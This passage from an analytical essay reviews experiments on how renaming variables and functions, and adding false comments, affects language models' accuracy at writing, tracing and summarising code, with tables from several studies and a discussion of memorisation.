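| New short descriptive names | 77.9% | 86.2% | 98.6% | 68.2% |
| Placeholders | 61.9% | 63.0% | 93.1% | 41.4% |
| Common names from other code | 56.1% | 60.5% | 85.6% | 37.3% |
| No example at all | 39.8% | 38.4% | 55.3% | 30.9% |

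An example with placeholders was still much better than none. GPT-4o-mini kept more than half of the benefit. Common but unrelated names were worse than placeholders for all four models, the same order as in Face/Off. (In Java, Qwen2.5-7B was an exception by about two points.)

The size of the placeholder effect is harder to reconcile with Face/Off. GPT-4o-mini lost 4.3 points to placeholders there and 16.6 here, even though the prompt here contained both a full description and a correct answer. No drop was justified, because the placeholders removed no information that the models needed to solve the problem.

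A likely reason is that in Face/Off the model continues code that is already part of its answer, whereas here it has to work out what the example does, recognize that this matches the description, and then write its own solution. Descriptive names make that matching much easier, which helps a reader with limited effort but not an ideal one. The models also don't seem to copy mechanically. In one failure that Li and colleagues print, GPT-4o-mini changed `var0`, `var1` and `var2` back into `grid`, `i` and `n`, and got a condition wrong in the process. Codex similarly tended to avoid the random identifiers in Shirafuji and colleagues' exercises.

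Placeholder names lowered the score of the stronger model, Qwen2.5-32B, by 5.5 points in Python and less than one point in Java. They lowered the score of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B by 23.5 points in Python and 26.5 in Java. The effect of placeholders therefore varies between language models, even within one family.

New descriptive names worked about as well as the original ones. But the new names were often close to the old ones, so a model that had memorised the original solution might still have recalled it. The result therefore doesn't establish that meaning matters and exact wording doesn't.

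Li and colleagues also altered the examples without changing the names. For GPT-4o-mini in Python, removing all indentation lowered the score by less than a point and exchanging `for` and `while` loops lowered it by about nine, while replacing names with placeholders lowered it by almost seventeen. Few experiments directly compare a lexical change with a syntactic one. The result supports the view that names matter more to this model than the form of a loop, but the comparison doesn't include a change in what the program does.

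The other half of the study complicates the advice to use descriptive names. It tested models on DevEval, a set of tasks from real software projects, with examples taken from elsewhere in the same project. GPT-4o-mini scored 37.9% with the original names in the examples, 31.7% with placeholders, 27.9% with new short descriptive names, 23.3% with common names from other code and 14.9% with no examples. All four models did worse with the new descriptive names than with placeholders. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite scored lower with examples that used the new names (11.1%) than with no examples (12.9%).

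Li and colleagues think the result arose because the new names resembled the originals less closely on DevEval than on LeetCode. A more specific reason may be that code in a project has to work with the rest of it, including callers that may need to use a parameter's real name. A sensible-looking replacement could lead the model to use a name that doesn't exist, whereas the model is less likely to treat `var0` as part of the project's interface. If so, the new names did harm because they were plausible but wrong, and the near-synonyms in Face/Off may have done harm in the same way.

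### What is known about newer models

Both of these 2026 publications tested models from 2024. No published experiment seems to have measured pass@1 in code generation after renaming for a model released in 2026, so the figures above may not apply to current models.

Two recent studies come close to measuring how renaming affects code generation. Spiess and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on renamed code, but asked them to predict its output rather than write code. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to restore two scrambled JavaScript programs that contained wrong names. The model kept wrong names in every run with the basic prompt, but corrected them when the code was readable to begin with. Restoring a program is a form of writing code, but the experiment tracked which names survived and did not measure pass@1.

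## What renaming does when the whole program is given

When a prompt contains a whole program and its input, the output can be worked out without the names, so renaming should not lower accuracy. This makes execution prediction a cleaner test than code generation, where renaming may also remove part of the task's specification. If a model predicts the output of `count_vowels("planet")` correctly but fails when the function is renamed `harbour`, the error can't be explained by missing information.

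We can't tell from the error alone why the model failed. It may have used the original names as a shortcut, remembered the answer from training, or confused one renamed variable with another. The result also depends heavily on whether the model has to answer directly or can first write out what each line does (chain-of-thought prompting).

### Four kinds of new names

Le and colleagues selected difficult programs by keeping only those whose cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code, was above a threshold. This left 37 items from ClassEval, a collection of Python classes, and 96 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of solutions to programming puzzles. Four models, prompted to work through the code step by step, predicted each output five times.

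Le and colleagues executed the renamed code to check its behaviour. These are the pass@1 scores for three of the models:

| Collection | Model | Original names | Placeholders | Look-alike strings | Medical terms | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval | GPT-4o | 76.6% | 70.2% | 74.7% | 75.1% | 71.1% |
| ClassEval | DeepSeek V3 | 90.0% | 85.5% | 69.3% | 89.8% | 88.8% |
| ClassEval | Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1% | 83.4% | 72.0% | 79.9% | 80.8% |
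| LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

Including the fourth model, Qwen3-Coder, the score fell in 31 of the 32 comparisons between original and new names. The exception is Llama 4 Maverick with placeholders on ClassEval. Many of the drops are modest. Le and colleagues write that nearly all models suffered double-digit drops on LiveCodeBench, but the score fell by ten points or more in only six of the 16 comparisons there.

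Averaged over the four models, look-alike strings lowered scores the most, by about 9 points on ClassEval and 14 on LiveCodeBench. Misleading names lowered them by 4 and 3. On LiveCodeBench, look-alike strings lowered every model's score more than the other three schemes did, but on ClassEval, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder lost more from misleading names.

This fits poorly with the idea that models fail at execution prediction mainly because they are misled by what the names suggest. Look-alike strings suggest nothing about what the code does, so the models more likely have trouble telling variables apart. Le and colleagues favour memorisation as the explanation, and they ran a separate check for memorised answers.

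The samples are too small to support fine distinctions, and Le and colleagues give no margins of error. One ClassEval item is worth 2.7 points, so GPT-4o's loss of 6.4 points with placeholders is between two and three items. DeepSeek V3's loss of 20.7 points with look-alike strings is almost eight items. If ten items had gone from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. But that loss is also the largest of the 15 ClassEval drops, and the largest of many results tends to be partly due to luck. Llama 4 Maverick's loss of 23.8 points on LiveCodeBench is about 23 items, which chance can't plausibly explain.

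The 31 falls out of 32 are also weaker evidence than they appear, because each model has only one original score per collection, and all four renamed versions are compared with it. A lucky run on the original code would produce four apparent losses. Still, the average score with new names is below the original in all eight combinations of model and collection. The experiment therefore supports the claim that renaming tends to lower accuracy on these programs, but it can't reliably rank the four schemes for any one model on ClassEval.

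### Small losses for most models

Spiess and colleagues tested 14 models on far more programs, the 800 short functions of CRUXEval. They replaced identifiers with common names from real Python projects and instructed the models to answer directly and output nothing extra.

All 14 models scored lower after renaming, by 4.3 points on average. Much of that average comes from GPT-5.2, which fell from 99.2% to 75.8%. The other 13 models lost 2.8 points on average. Gemini 3 Pro went from 99.2% to 98.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

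Spiess and colleagues checked each model with McNemar's test, which uses only the programs where the model got one version right and the other wrong. It tests whether those programs split more unevenly between the two versions than chance would produce. Six of the 14 drops were statistically significant. The researchers did not correct for running many tests, so one of the weaker results could be a false positive.

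CRUXEval is a mild test of renaming because every function in it already has the uninformative name `f`. The structural edits that Spiess and colleagues made, such as exchanging `for` and `while` loops or inserting code that never runs, lowered scores by 4.9 points on average, slightly more than renaming did. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, lost 9.3 points from the structural edits and 3.3 from renaming, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 3.5 and 0.9.

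So names were not a special weakness of these models on this benchmark. The comparison with structural changes is imperfect, since inserted code also makes the input longer, but it doesn't support the view that renaming harms models' performance most.

Another of their analyses is relevant to the reader with limited effort. They counted the decisions each program makes as it runs, meaning every loop check and condition. Pooled over all the models, accuracy was 58.5% when a run involved at most one decision and 33.7% when it involved more than 27. Most models evidently make mistakes when tracing code, although programs with many decisions may be harder in other ways too. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model whose accuracy did not tend to decline as decisions increased. Renaming also barely affected it, as one would expect if names mainly help models that trace code unreliably. But one model is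 weak evidence for that, and the analysis doesn't show whether renaming does more harm on longer runs.

### Why GPT-5.2's score fell

GPT-5.2's loss of more than 23 points is the most striking renaming result for a recent model, and it is easy to misread. Spiess and colleagues ran three other tests in which they left the names alone:

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
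| Nothing | 99.2% | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| Names | 75.8% | 93.9% | 98.4% |
| Code structure | 76.4% | 87.9% | 95.8% |
| Program inputs | 79.6% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Wording of the prompt | 76.2% | 97.1% | 99.4% |

The last two rows cover 684 of the 800 programs. On those 684, GPT-5.2 scored 99.1% before the changes. The input test kept each program's original code but used ten new inputs. The prompt test kept the original programs and inputs. Spiess and colleagues only added instructions to track types and consider exceptions (errors that stop a program), with a worked example of an exception.

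GPT-5.2 scored 99% with one exact combination of code, input and prompt, but only about 76% to 80% after each change tested. Because the drop was not specific to renaming, it is not evidence that GPT-5.2 depends on names. The open question is why the model scored so much higher with that one combination.

One possible explanation is that the model's training data included the benchmark. CRUXEval dates from 2024, and OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.2* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 31 August 2025. A model that had memorised the answers would be nearly perfect on the original items but drop to its real ability on any altered version.

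This explanation fits the results for names, structure and inputs well, but the prompt result less easily. Under the new wording, GPT-5.2 scored 76.2% on the original inputs and 76.0% on the new ones, so the original items had almost no advantage left. If the model had simply learned which output goes with which program and input, some of that advantage should have survived. For memorization to explain this, the model's memory would have to depend on the wording of the whole prompt, which is possible because CRUXEval published its prompt along with the benchmark.

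The default settings also matter. Spiess and colleagues accessed GPT-5.2 through OpenAI's programming interface without changing any settings, because developers often do the same. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.2*, explains that a setting called reasoning effort controls how much the model reasons before it responds. The guide and the model's documentation page both list the default as `none`. Since the prompt also ruled out extra output, GPT-5.2 probably answered without writing out any intermediate steps.

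A score of 76–80% is unremarkable for a model answering that way. In a separate experiment, *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored about 71% on CRUXEval when they answered directly, while three models that reason before answering scored 93–98%. GPT-5.2's scores on the altered programs are closer to the direct-answer scores, and its score on the original programs is at the level of the reasoning models.

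The guide also warns that the prompt matters when reasoning effort is `none`, and the exception tests support this. On inputs that crash the program, GPT-5.2 identified the right exception in only 14.8% of cases with the original prompt, which doesn't mention exceptions, and in 80.6% with a revised prompt that does. With the revised prompt, GPT-5.2 also wrongly predicted exceptions in about 4% of the cases where it had previously given the right value, which is too few to explain a fall of 23 points on the original items.

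Default settings can't be the whole explanation, because they presumably applied to the run that scored 99% too.

To explain why the smaller GPT-5 Nano held up better, Spiess and colleagues suggest that it may be a quantised version of GPT-5, with the network's numbers stored at lower precision, and that this may have made it less prone to overfitting. They didn't test this hypothesis, and it addresses GPT-5 Nano's stability more than GPT-5.2's near-perfect original score. A difference in reasoning effort would be a simpler explanation. According to OpenAI's guide, GPT-5.2 accepts certain settings only when its reasoning effort is `none`, and GPT-5 Nano rejects those settings, which suggests that GPT-5 Nano always does some reasoning.

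The most plausible explanation combines two of these ideas: GPT-5.2 can solve a little over three quarters of such problems without intermediate reasoning, and familiarity with the exact prompts raised its score on the originals to 99%. Some setting may also have differed between the original run and the others. Repeating every condition at both `none` and `medium` effort would help to distinguish these explanations. If the altered versions also reached the high nineties at `medium`, the lack of reasoning would explain the low scores, and only the 99% at `none` would still need an explanation.

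### Function names, false comments and room to work

Lam and colleagues also measured what renaming does to direct answers, using 17 models. They tested all 800 CRUXEval programs and 479 questions from LiveCodeBench, and replaced names with placeholders such as `Var_1`. They made several other changes separately, none of which affects the output the model has to predict. These are the average changes in score, in percentage points:

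| Change to the program | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders for all names | −2.4 | −8.2 |
| Conditions rewritten in a convoluted form | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| Irrelevant code added | −8.0 | −3.9 |
| False comments about what the code does | −12.0 | −16.0 |
| The same kind of false statements in `print` commands | −12.3 | −15.0 |
| False hints about the result | −7.1 | −17.8 |

The CRUXEval figure for placeholders is close to the 2.8 points that Spiess and colleagues' other 13 models lost, even though the replacement names differed in kind. When functions are already called `f`, renaming everything else lowers models' scores only slightly.

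The loss from renaming is more than three times as large on LiveCodeBench as on CRUXEval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, lost 16.8 points on LiveCodeBench and 1.7 on CRUXEval. Lam and colleagues attribute the difference to LiveCodeBench's meaningful function names. Its variable names are unlikely to be responsible. Le and colleagues found that their median length is about two characters, compared with eight in ClassEval, so renaming them removed little information.

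One of the LiveCodeBench functions that Le and colleagues print, `makeSmallestPalindrome`, returns "efcfe" when given "egcfe". The code loops over all five positions, compares each letter with the one at the mirrored position, and writes the alphabetically earlier letter into both places. A reader who trusts the name can skip the loop and make the two halves match, choosing the earlier letter wherever they differ. This shortcut helps a reader with limited effort but not the ideal reader.

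But the function name could also help a model recall a solution it has seen, since the programs come from a public puzzle website. These figures don't separate the two explanations. The 479 LiveCodeBench questions come from only 85 solutions, so the sample is smaller than it looks.

False comments did more harm than placeholders on both collections. Python ignores comments, and adding one removes nothing from the code, so the ideal reader would again lose nothing. GPT-4o wrote the comments, and Lam and colleagues filtered them by hand to make sure they contradicted the code. Wrong names also did more harm than empty ones in Face/Off's completion test, but following the names could be reasonable there because the code was incomplete, whereas following a false comment is unreasonable when the whole program is given.

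Telling models to ignore all comments hardly helped when they had to answer directly. On LiveCodeBench, false comments lowered GPT-4o's score from 64.5% to 45.7%, and the instruction raised it only to 45.9%. When GPT-4o could work step by step, it scored 94.4% on clean code, 87.5% with false comments, and 89.4% with false comments and the instruction. The instruction helped DeepSeek-V3 more, raising its step-by-step score with false comments from 70.2% to 82.1%, though that was still ten points below its score on clean code.

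Answering step by step can also make models less sensitive to structural changes. Lam and colleagues combined placeholders, convoluted conditions and irrelevant code in one version of each program. On this version, GPT-4o lost 19.7% of its original score when it answered directly and 4.9% when it answered step by step. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, lost slightly more when it wrote out its steps. Writing out steps may help little if a model makes many errors in them.

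The three reasoning models, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, lost at most 1.8 points on the combined version, but they used more reasoning. On LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 906 reasoning tokens for the original programs and 1,618 for the altered ones. The students in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment also took longer with altered code, by about a minute.

These results support the limited-effort explanation's prediction that the drop should shrink when a model can write out its working. DeepSeek V3 offers a rough check for renaming alone. With placeholders on LiveCodeBench, it lost 16.4 points in Lam and colleagues' direct-answer test and 0.7 in Le and colleagues' step-by-step test. The two tests used different selections of programs and perhaps different versions of the model, and a model that scores 99% on the original programs has few errors left for renaming to expose. Even so,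 the gap is large. Working step by step doesn't always keep the drop small, though, since Llama 4 Maverick did so and still lost 15 points to placeholders on the same benchmark.

Reasoning did not protect every model from false hints. When the LiveCodeBench programs contained such hints, o3-mini at its high reasoning setting fell from 100% to 71.6%, while DeepSeek-R1 lost less than a percentage point. A model that can compute the right answer can therefore still give a wrong one based on a plausible statement in the code.

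In the published version, Lam and colleagues report an average performance drop of 23.2%, or 13.8% with step-by-step reasoning. These figures cover the whole set of changes, including the false comments and hints, so they don't measure the effect of renaming alone. When the only change was replacing names with placeholders, performance fell by an average of 4.6 percentage points across both collections with direct answers.

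### When nearby code determines the answer

Predicting an output can take dozens of steps. Shen and colleagues ran a control experiment with a question that the code also answers, but usually in far fewer steps. They asked models for the type of a variable, the kind of value it holds, such as an integer, a piece of text or a dictionary. In the vowel counter, `total` starts at 0 and goes up by 1, so it must be an integer. Renaming it `names_by_id` would suggest a dictionary, but the two lines that use it would still show that it holds an integer.

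The experiment used 317 variables from 217 real Python projects. An automatic screen kept only variables whose type the surrounding code determines, and type annotations and comments that revealed the answer were removed. Each variable appeared under its original name, under a placeholder, and under a real name that belongs to a conflicting type. The models chose each variable's type from 15 options.

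| Name of the variable | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Placeholder | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Conflicting | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

Renaming changed scores by between −3.2 and +2.2 points relative to the original names, and none of these changes was statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini scored 5.4 points higher with conflicting names than with placeholders, which was the only significant difference and the opposite of what was expected.

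Accuracy stayed between 85% and 89% with the conflicting names. Each of those names suggests a wrong answer, so accuracy should have fallen sharply if these models were unable to disregard names. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini are also among the models that did markedly worse with borrowed names in Face/Off's completion test, so the same models can follow names in one task and disregard them in another. Anyone making a general claim has to specify what kind of task it covers and how much other evidence the model has.

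A reader making a limited effort would behave in much the same way. Two nearby lines are enough to tell that `total` is an integer, so relying on its name saves almost no reading, whereas the name `makeSmallestPalindrome` can save the reader from working through a whole loop.

The control is an easy test, though, and Shen and colleagues present it as a supplement to their main experiments. Most of the variables had simple types on which the models already scored close to the maximum, and the errors were concentrated among dictionaries. Only one name changed at a time, so every other name in the code could still serve as a clue. The lack of a significant fall also doesn't prove that renaming had no effect. The margin of error on GPT-4o-mini's 5.4-point difference was a little over four points either way. With similar margins elsewhere, the experiment could have missed a real loss of two or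 three points.

*Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a much harder test of types, with a less reassuring result. It uses 188 tasks built from the standard library of Haskell, a programming language with a strict type system. Each task gives the code of a function and the types of everything it calls, and the model has to state the function's type. An algorithm can derive the answer from this information alone, so the justified drop is again zero.

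He and colleagues then replaced every name at once. Functions and variables became `f1`, `f2` and so on, and built-in types such as `Int` became `T1`, `T2` and so on. The best of the 64 models they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 55.85% of the renamed tasks. This score alone doesn't show how much renaming lowered its performance, and the tasks demand more deduction than recognising that a counter is an integer. The renaming is also more drastic than in the other experiments. An ordinary Python renaming leaves `+`, `len` and `int` in place, and a model can use what it knows about them. In the renamed Haskell tasks even the operators are numbered placeholders, so the model has to derive the answer entirely from the types in the prompt.

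## Names that point to the wrong meaning

Renaming may lower a model's score because the model treats the new names as accurate and answers for the program they describe. Lost information can't explain the drop when the code still determines the answer.

In the version of the vowel counter called `count_consonants`, the function and variable names all fit a program that counts consonants. Only the test `in "aeiou"` shows that it counts vowels, and the model gives that line too little weight. For the input "planet", it therefore counts the consonants p, l, n and t and outputs 4 instead of 2.

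A model that makes this mistake is very sensitive to the meaning of words. To reach 4, it has to connect "consonant" with the right letters and count them. If the meaning of words had no effect on the model, `count_consonants` would cause no more errors than `harbour`. The model goes wrong because the English meaning of the name overrides the program semantics. So if this explanation is right, the drop is poor evidence for the common claim that models follow surface form and not meaning.

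### Do the wrong answers follow the names?

An accuracy score can't confirm the explanation, because 4 and 5 both count as wrong. A directional test records which wrong answers the model gives. These should cluster at 4 if the names mislead the model, but scatter over 1, 3, 5 and other values if the new names only make the code harder to follow.

The model will sometimes answer 4 by accident, so the test needs a baseline, such as how often it answers 4 when the names are placeholders. The input also has to produce different outputs for the actual program and the one its names suggest. The word "data" has two vowels and two consonants, so a model could follow the misleading names completely and still get the right answer.

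Shen and colleagues ran a directional test on functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of open-source code with its documentation. They showed the model a function and two descriptions, and asked it to choose between them. One description was the function's own. The other belonged to the program that had supplied the borrowed names. These are the shares of correct choices:

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Borrowed names |
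|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

With only two options, every wrong choice favours the program that the names came from. The evidence that borrowed names steer models towards that program therefore comes from the comparison with placeholders. Llama 3 chose the wrong description for 1.4% of functions with placeholders and for 26.7% with borrowed names. GPT-3.5-turbo's result is harder to interpret, because 52% is about what random guessing would achieve. It also lost 11 points with placeholders, so missing information probably explains part of its fall.

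The placeholder scores also help show whether the wrong choices were reasonable. In the completion test, borrowed names may sometimes have been the best evidence available. In this test, three models chose correctly about 99% of the time without descriptive names, so the rest of the code was enough for them to tell the two descriptions apart.

The models were given the whole function, and a closer reading would usually have shown which description was correct. This weakens the defence that they reasonably let a strong hint from the names outweigh a rough impression of the code. A rough impression is enough to choose correctly when the names are neutral, because the two descriptions usually concern unrelated programs.

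Borrowed names match the wrong description, but they also fill the code with irrelevant words, which placeholders don't. The experiment lacks a control with names from a third program, unrelated to either description, which would add only the irrelevant words. If accuracy stayed near 99% with such names, the match with the wrong description would have to be misleading the models.

### Partial shifts

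The borrowed names only partly changed the models' summaries. Shen and colleagues had models summarise the renamed functions in one sentence, then compared the wording with the function's true description, the description of the program that had supplied the names, and a random description. The summaries were closest to the true description and furthest from the random one. The order was the same when the researchers used the models' own summaries of the two programs for comparison.

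These averages could come from a few summaries that described the wrong program entirely, or from small errors in most of them. The measure also counts shared words, so a summary that described the behaviour correctly but used a borrowed name would register as a shift towards the wrong program.

Another of their experiments shows that it matters which kind of name is replaced. They replaced one identifier at a time and scored the resulting summaries against the true description. The average score was lowest after they replaced a function name (16.8), followed by a parameter (18.5) and a local variable (19.0). Function names appeared only 1.1 times per function on average, compared with 3.3 for parameters and 2.5 for local variables, so the size of the effect didn't depend simply on how much of the text had changed. A function name usually summarises the whole function, so changing its meaning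 should matter most.

Names can mislead a model even when they all come from the right program. In the mean absolute deviation problem, Shen and colleagues also swapped the names `mean` and `mean_absolute_deviation`. GPT-3.5-turbo returned the variable now called `mean_absolute_deviation`, although it held the ordinary mean.

Warning the models helped a little. Shen and colleagues told them that the names might have been altered and asked them to substitute placeholders before summarising the code. They also tried giving examples of renamed code with correct summaries. Both measures improved several scores on code with borrowed names, but no model did as well as it had with the original names. The best results for GPT-3.5-turbo and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 were below their scores on code that had placeholders from the start. The borrowed names were still in the prompt, and the instruction to replace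 them evidently didn't cancel their influence.

### A test with room for other errors

In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the code or the names and comments when the two conflict. They built 45 short Python functions in matching versions. In one version, the names and comments agreed with the code. In others, a small edit to the wording (such as changing "even" to "odd") or to the code made them disagree. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (small by current standards) wrote out the output they predicted. The researchers then sorted the answers by whether they matched the code, the misleading words, both or neither.

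Editing the words lowered accuracy by 20 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 40 to 44 points for the other three models. Up to 49% of answers matched the misleading words, depending on the model and the type of conflict, and in several cases these answers outnumbered the correct ones.

Those percentages don't show how often misleading names cause errors in ordinary code. Abdelsalam and colleagues kept a pair of functions only if the conflict had misled at least one of the four models. Some of the misleading words were in comments, which Lam and colleagues had already found more harmful than placeholder names. In the even/odd example that Abdelsalam and colleagues print, the output is either `True` or `False`, so any wrong value matches the misleading word. The vowel counter would be a better test because it allows many wrong answers.

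The models also wrote unit tests, which are short checks that a function returns the expected value. In 18% to 42% of the checks, the expected value was the one the misleading words implied, and in 9% to 23% it matched neither the words nor the code. Up to 15% used inputs like "data", for which the words and the code give the same answer.

Following the names is easier to defend when a model is writing tests than when it is predicting output. If a function called `count_consonants` returns 2 for "planet", a test that expects 4 may reveal a real bug. The model has to guess whether the name or the code is wrong, because the prompt doesn't include enough information to decide.

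### People and models on the same programs

In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, misleading names had barely changed students' average accuracy. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave seven small language models the same 20 Python and JavaScript programs and compared the results. Five of the models scored below 25% in every version, so they reveal little about renaming. These are the accuracy figures for the other two and for the students, grouped by experience:

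| Who predicted the output | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| Beginners | 34.2% | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| Intermediate students | 45.1% | 43.1% | 37.5% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |

The models' figures are averages over 21 prompts, some of which left them hardly any room to reason. Their overall level therefore can't be compared with the students', but the changes from one column to the next are informative. As the explanation predicts, misleading names did much more harm than uninformative ones. They lowered these two models' figures by 10 to 12 points, compared with at most one point for uninformative names.

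Most of the decline was in JavaScript, though. When misleading names replaced uninformative ones, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 58% to 38% on the ten JavaScript programs and from 70% to 65% on the ten Python programs. SmolLM3-3B lost 19 points in JavaScript and one in Python. With so few programs, a few especially misleading names could account for this.

The most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the originals, and no model showed the same pattern. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen suggest that experts rely less on names and more on the structure of the code. That would explain why misleading names didn't hurt their scores, but not why their scores rose. The study had 600 answers across five versions of the code and three levels of experience, or about 40 for each combination, so a rise of 15 points could easily be chance.

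They also used 50 other programs and nine models to test whether misleading names make models confidently wrong, as a reader who trusted the names would be. They measured confidence by the average log-probability a model assigned to the tokens in its own response. They counted an error as confident if that figure was at least one standard deviation above the average for its group.

They then divided the responses both by how far the new names were in meaning from the old ones and by how much of the model's uncertainty fell on identifiers as it wrote.

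| Responses to code with misleading names | Number | Correct | Confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change in meaning, little uncertainty at names | 202 | 31.7% | 5.0% |
| Large change in meaning | 450 | 33.1% | 6.9% |
| High uncertainty at names | 450 | 36.0% | 8.4% |
| Both of these together | 80 | 21.3% | 10.0% |

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen conclude that misleading names trigger confident errors only when both conditions are present. The fall in accuracy in the last row fits that conclusion, but the confident-error figures support it only weakly. The 10% rate represents eight of 80 responses, and uncertainty at the names alone had already raised the rate to 8.4%.

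Misleading names also did not generally make wrong answers more confident. Compared with uninformative names, they lowered confidence in wrong answers for 26 of the 50 programs and raised it for 24. If the models had simply followed the misleading names, their wrong answers should usually have become more confident. The models' uncertainty at the names suggests instead that they sometimes detect the conflict between the names and the code but still get the answer wrong.

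A model can also repeat a wrong name without being misled by it. Guzmán Lorenzo found that when Claude Opus 4.6 carried wrong names over into code it reconstructed, its comments still described the operation correctly in 15 of 17 runs on one program.

### Earlier attempts to separate helpful names from harmful ones

Researchers studied misleading names before chatbots became common programming tools. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that had to suggest a name for a sorting function. The model correctly suggested `sort` when the function's array was named `arr`, but suggested `open` when the researchers renamed the array `f`. They think this happened because programmers often use `f` for a file, especially in functions that open one.

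Their method, CREAM, tries to keep the useful part of the names' influence and remove the misleading part. The model scores each possible answer three times, using only the names, only the rest of the code, and both together. The final score is

score = S_code + S_both + (1 − α) × S_names

where α is between 0 and 1. The higher α is, the less the answer depends on what the names alone would suggest. For `count_consonants`, the names alone would strongly favour "counts consonants", and CREAM would reduce the weight of that guess. Names can still contribute through S_both, where the model sees them alongside the code.

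Gao and colleagues tested CREAM with several models, including CodeBERT. They replaced the identifiers in the test programs with random ones from the same dataset, and these were CodeBERT's scores:

| Task | Original names | Replaced names | Replaced names, with CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a function's name (F1) | 40.8 | 17.9 | 26.1 |
| Detecting defects (accuracy) | 63.5% | 57.2% | 62.0% |
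| Identifying the problem a program solves (accuracy) | 98.0% | 95.8% | 97.6% |

F1 measures the overlap between the suggested name and the real one. CREAM recovered about a third of the loss on that task and more than three quarters on the other two. Some of the loss in the first row was justified, because the names inside a function are good evidence of what its programmer called it.

Only part of the recovery comes from discounting the names. On PHP functions, CodeBERT's F1 score with replaced names was 23.4. Training it to use the names and the code separately raised the score to 31.3, even with α set to zero. Discounting the names-only guess raised it further, to 35.8. Well over half the improvement therefore came from the change in training, which also gave the model practice at reading code with no names.

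*How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared random strings with shuffled names, which are real names moved to the wrong places. A sorting function might be renamed `aes_encryption`. The paper tested GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT that also learns how data moves through a program. One task was to find the one function from 1,000 that matched a description. The score is the average of 1 divided by the correct function's rank, so first place earns 100% and second place 50%. The other task was to recognise when two pieces of code do the same thing.

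| Java test | Original names | Random strings | Shuffled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, function names replaced | 70.4% | 60.9% | 58.4% |
| Search, all names replaced | 70.4% | 17.4% | 17.0% |
| Matching code, all names replaced (F1) | 94.9% | 86.8% | 84.8% |

Models did worse on average with shuffled names than with random strings, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues infer that shuffled names can mislead them. The difference is small, however. When the researchers replaced every name in the search task, random strings lowered performance by 53 points, and shuffled names lowered it by less than half a point more. In some of their other comparisons, the models did equally well with both, or slightly better with shuffled names.

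Their design probably understates the harm that misleading names can do to a model trained on ordinary code. They trained a separate model for each kind of renaming, so a model tested on shuffled names had already learned from code in which names were unreliable.

### Where the explanation falls short

Misleading words can explain why borrowed names did more harm than placeholders, both in the choice between descriptions and in the completion scores. This explanation is also compatible with Shen and colleagues' type-inference control, where nearby code was enough to counteract names that suggested the wrong type.

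Placeholders such as `func0` lowered scores both in Lam and colleagues' direct-answer test and in Li and colleagues' worked examples. Following a wrong meaning can't explain these losses, because a placeholder doesn't suggest one.

The explanation also fails where misleading names did the least harm. On LiveCodeBench, Le and colleagues found that misleading names lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick less than any other kind of new name did. Both models worked through the code step by step, so they could have noticed that the names were wrong. That could explain the small drop with misleading names, but not the larger drop with placeholders, which have no wrong meaning to notice. Something else must have lowered the scores, and it had less effect when the variables had ordinary programming names, even false ones.

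## Memorised token patterns

Language models learn from public code, and researchers build many benchmarks from it, so a model may already have seen a test program or many like it. If so, a familiar name such as `count_vowels` can trigger recall of memorised text. Renaming removes that cue, so the model has to work out the answer instead.

Any new name removes the key, so this explanation, which Le and colleagues and Mouselinos and colleagues favour, also covers the losses with placeholders.

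### Whole programs and common idioms

"Memorisation" covers two things here. A model can recall a whole benchmark item, such as a puzzle and its published solution. It can also rely on idioms, the combinations of names and structure that programmers often reuse. For example, thousands of programs that begin with `total = 0` and a loop end with `return total`, and a model can use that pattern in a program nobody has written before.

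| What the experimenter does | If the model recalls the whole item | If the model relies on idioms |
|---|---|---|
| Renames a program from the training data | Score falls | Score falls |
| Renames a program the model has never seen | No change | Score falls |
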